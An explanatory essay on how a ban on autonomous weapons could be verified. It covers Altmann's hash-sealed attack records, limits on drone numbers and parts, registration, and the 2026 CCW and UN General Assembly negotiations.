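Few drones carry a reliable record of their targeting decisions, so investigators struggle to reconstruct those decisions from a wreck. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record every attack in a form they can't secretly change later. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains how this would work. The method needs no scarce hardware, so it doesn't depend on only a few companies making the drones.

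### Sealing a record of each attack

Altmann starts from a rule that an accountable person must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. Remotely piloted weapons would stay legal. He would exempt close-range defences with an automatic mode, such as Phalanx, an American gun system that protects ships from missiles. An inspector would check compliance as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent and received. The recording runs from just before the choice of target until just after the order to attack, and it names the operator and the commander.
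2. The weapon separately records events such as a missile launch, with the time.
3. Software calculates a hash of each record, as in Shavit's scheme for data centres, and stores it with the time in a "glass box" that inspectors can read. The full records stay with the army in "black boxes".
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it beside its own.
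5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes during regular visits or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, they select some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the full records. They recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones they collected.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. The hashes take up hardly any space. If Ukraine had sealed two records for each of the 4 million drones it made in 2025, at 32 bytes per hash, the year's hashes would have totaled 256 megabytes.

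### What a sealed record proves

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the inspectors collected the hash. The control station's hash on the weapon also shows that the station and the weapon were in contact around the time of the attack. Inspectors can then use the record to check how long the operator looked at a target before approving it, which they cannot learn from wreckage.

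The hash doesn't prove that the record was genuine when the army made it. Someone could sit at a console and press a button while software chose the targets, or the army could film a staged attack. If the army can also tamper with the glass boxes, it has until the next collection to finish the forgery. Monthly visits would give it up to a month, but automatic collection could cut that to minutes. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and to test the scheme.

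Cheap drones are particularly hard to verify because most small attack drones explode, so their records can't be recovered afterward as a reusable drone's can. Altmann proposes that these drones send their information to the control station before they strike, and that the station calculate both hashes. This removes the independent copy on the weapon, so all the evidence comes from equipment that the army kept.

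If jamming cuts a drone's radio link and the drone finishes its approach alone, it can no longer receive the station's hash, even though a pilot chose the target. Inspectors would have to accept records that stop when the link does, and an army could then blame jamming for attacks that nobody controlled.

Inspectors also can't select an attack that the army never logged. The other side could report the times of attacks it suffered, but 4 million drones a year is one every eight seconds, so almost any reported time would match some record. A serial number from a wreck would be a better test. If each record included the drone's serial number, inspectors could demand the record for that drone and check that the record's hash was already on their list. This would work even on drones that encrypt their data, because inspectors wouldn't need to read the drone's memory. However, armies would have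 to mark their drones permanently, and an army that wanted to cheat would have a good reason not to do so.

### Why an army might withhold its records

A hash reveals almost nothing, but the full record may show how well the drone's sensors work, how its operators choose targets and where a unit was fighting. It may also show a mistake that killed civilians, which could help prosecutors convict the operator or the commander.

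Altmann would therefore delay the request until the record no longer affects the fighting, which he thinks would take months and probably not much more than a year. That may be long enough in a short war, but the full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and a video from last year could still reveal tactics an army is using. Altmann says it is unknown whether states would release their records.

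A treaty could count every missing record as a violation, but armies lose equipment in ordinary fighting. If enemy fire destroyed 5% of a state's records, inspectors would have to excuse those losses, and the state could hide some autonomous attacks among them. A neutral body could hold encrypted copies of the full records to prevent this, but then a state would have to trust that nobody could steal and decrypt them.

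Altmann wants a ban partly because autonomous weapons may break the laws of war, and partly because two armies that rely on such weapons could escalate a crisis within seconds. Sealed records address the first concern much better than the second, because they could expose an army that regularly attacks without human control but give no warning of a sudden change. For example, an army could comply for ten years and then install autonomous software on the day a war starts.

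### Limits on size, payload and numbers

Altmann argues that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and he doesn't expect these countries to give them up soon.

Size and payload are less useful than they used to be for identifying military drones. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, explains that a high payload once suggested a military purpose, but civilian drones now carry cargo and scientific equipment. Owners can also remove weapons and software before an inspection, so inspectors learn only how the drone is equipped that day. Alwardt doubts that demonstrations would help, because states could easily deceive the inspectors. Alwardt also doubts that states would let inspectors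 examine their software.

Limits on numbers could work for large drones. A Shahed-136 is about 3.5 metres long, so inspectors could count such drones at declared bases, as they once counted tanks. The limit could cover both piloted and autonomous drones, so inspectors would not have to find out whether a person or software chooses the targets. But the count would soon be out of date. A Ukrainian intelligence source said Russia's main factory was making more than 5,500 a month, and at that rate Russia could replace a destroyed stock of 10,000 in under two months.

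Altmann suggests that states also exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons, and let inspectors visit bases and watch military exercises. These measures would make an undeclared type easier to notice, but they would not reveal its software.

### Registration and controls on parts

Many governments already register civilian drones. In the United States, owners must register most drones over 250 grams, and since March 2024 the aviation regulator has enforced a rule that these drones identify themselves by radio in flight. The signal gives the drone's position and the location of either its pilot or its take-off point, so a police officer with a receiver can use it to find someone flying near an airport. If the police detect a drone by other means and it sends no signal, that alone makes it suspicious.

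Like China's registration rule, this would tell an inspector little about an army's drones.

Alwardt suggests controlling a few key components instead of whole weapons, but it is hard to name one that only autonomous weapons need. Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, although Western governments had restricted exports of such electronics to Russia since 2022. Explosives are a better candidate, because farm drones don't need warheads and many governments already license the sale of explosives and detonators. These controls might stop a small group but not a state that makes its own explosives.

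### Rules on use

Alwardt also proposes international rules on how armies use uncrewed weapons. The rules could restrict where armies use them, for what kinds of operation, or with which capabilities. For example, states could ban them from cities or reserve certain decisions for people. Such rules avoid the need to distinguish military drones from civilian ones, but Alwardt found no proven way to verify compliance.

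A ban on all uncrewed attacks in cities would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous attacks there, but armies would have to give up far more to comply with it.

The table compares how these proposals would work against a state.

| Proposal | Does it find the weapon? | Does it separate human from software control? | Does it work before an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on size, range or payload | Large drones only | No | Yes, until someone modifies or hides the drones |
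| Limits on numbers | Large drones only | No, but the limit can cover both | Yes, if inspectors count often enough |
| Registration and remote identification | Mostly civilian drones | No | Rarely |
| Controls on parts | Some shipments of parts | No | They may delay production |
| Rules on use, with investigation | Attacks, and drones left behind | Rarely, without records | No |
| Sealed records | Attacks that the army logs | Yes, if the records are honest | No |

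A state could combine a limit on large drones with sealed records for reusable ones. Neither measure would cover the small exploding drones that both sides use most in Ukraine, and nobody has a convincing method for verifying rules on them.

### Armed groups and criminals

Sealed records won't help against a criminal gang, which has no reason to keep them. But any attack by a gang is already a crime, so the difficulty for the police is finding the drone in time, not separating permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

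Registration may help if a gang buys an ordinary drone and doesn't tamper with it. If the gang builds its own or removes the transmitter, the police have to rely on informers, controls on explosives, and spotting suspicious purchases or test flights. Autonomy makes their work harder, because a drone that needs no radio link gives them no signal to trace to a pilot. An investigation afterwards might still lead to a conviction, but that prospect is unlikely to deter attackers who expect to die or escape.

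Governments can also try to keep military drones from reaching criminals. They could give each drone a serial number and check their stocks, but an army that loses thousands of drones a day can't easily tell a stolen one from one that crashed.

Rebel armies are a different case because the laws of war bind them too, and some want international recognition. Dozens of armed groups have signed pledges against landmines with the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. A rebel army with proper control stations could seal its records if it wanted to show it was complying, but outsiders would have even less power to make it release those records.

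### What states decided in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

An expert group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a definition of such weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. American and Russian diplomats had pushed for large cuts on the last day, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. They got the group to remove requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when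 using them, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike.

Losing the requirement for human review mattered most for verification. Altmann's records are designed to show whether a person made the decision. If no rule requires a person to decide, even a perfect record of an autonomous attack doesn't prove a violation. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

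On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine abstained, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by 2028.

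The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened during the final night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. By 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold criticizes the CCW process, but the final wording supports his account.

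Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to work out "an instrument", and that members will decide later whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear treaty mandate and again called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

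Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

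Voluntary norms are easier to agree on, but a government can change its own policy without consulting others. In June, President Donald Trump ordered that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. 谭 reports that several of the directive's provisions resemble those cut from the UN text, and that the government had not published a new version by late September.

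### The Trump-Xi understanding

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

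"Involved" is too vague to verify, even as a shared aim. The Asser Institute describes an attack about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that he expected such drones, once launched, to kill everything in the chosen zone. People chose the area and launched the drones, so they were involved. A rule that a person must approve each target would have forbidden the attack, but the understanding Bessent described might not have.

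### Could a ban work without inspectors?

The reported disputes in Geneva were mainly about whether new rules should be binding and whether existing law is enough. Altmann noted in 2024 that verification played a much smaller part in this debate than in earlier arms control. He adds that governments have sometimes used complaints about verification as a pretext for rejecting agreements they didn't want.

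A ban may be useful without formal inspections. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, argues that states can sometimes rely on their own intelligence gathering instead, and that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime. Most states have avoided using poison gas despite its military value, and the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked well so far. Rules work better when they are simple, such as "no gas", and when soldiers can follow them in practice. Early limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed partly because crews found them too hard to follow.

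These precedents are less encouraging for autonomous weapons than they first appear. Gas and blinding lasers cause recognisable injuries, so the victim's side knows when to retaliate, but an autonomous drone can cause the same injuries as a piloted one. CNAS also finds that weapons available to many countries are harder to control, because more countries have to agree.

A ban without inspectors could still do some good, as the landmine treaty has. It would discourage companies from advertising autonomous weapons and give soldiers a reason to refuse or report illegal orders. But it might also make violations harder to discover. Outsiders know how the drones near Bakhmut chose their targets because the manufacturer openly described it, and he would have had good reason to keep quiet if a treaty had banned them.

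Some researchers recommend starting with voluntary transparency. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI. The paper says it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and suggests that states first share information to reduce mistrust. Alwardt also proposes voluntary disclosure as an interim step.

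Sealed records could be useful even before a treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is genuine. A state could then defend itself against a false accusation by releasing the record of one attack. If the Kargu-2's operators in Libya had kept such records and been willing to release them, the records could have helped settle the dispute over who chose the targets.
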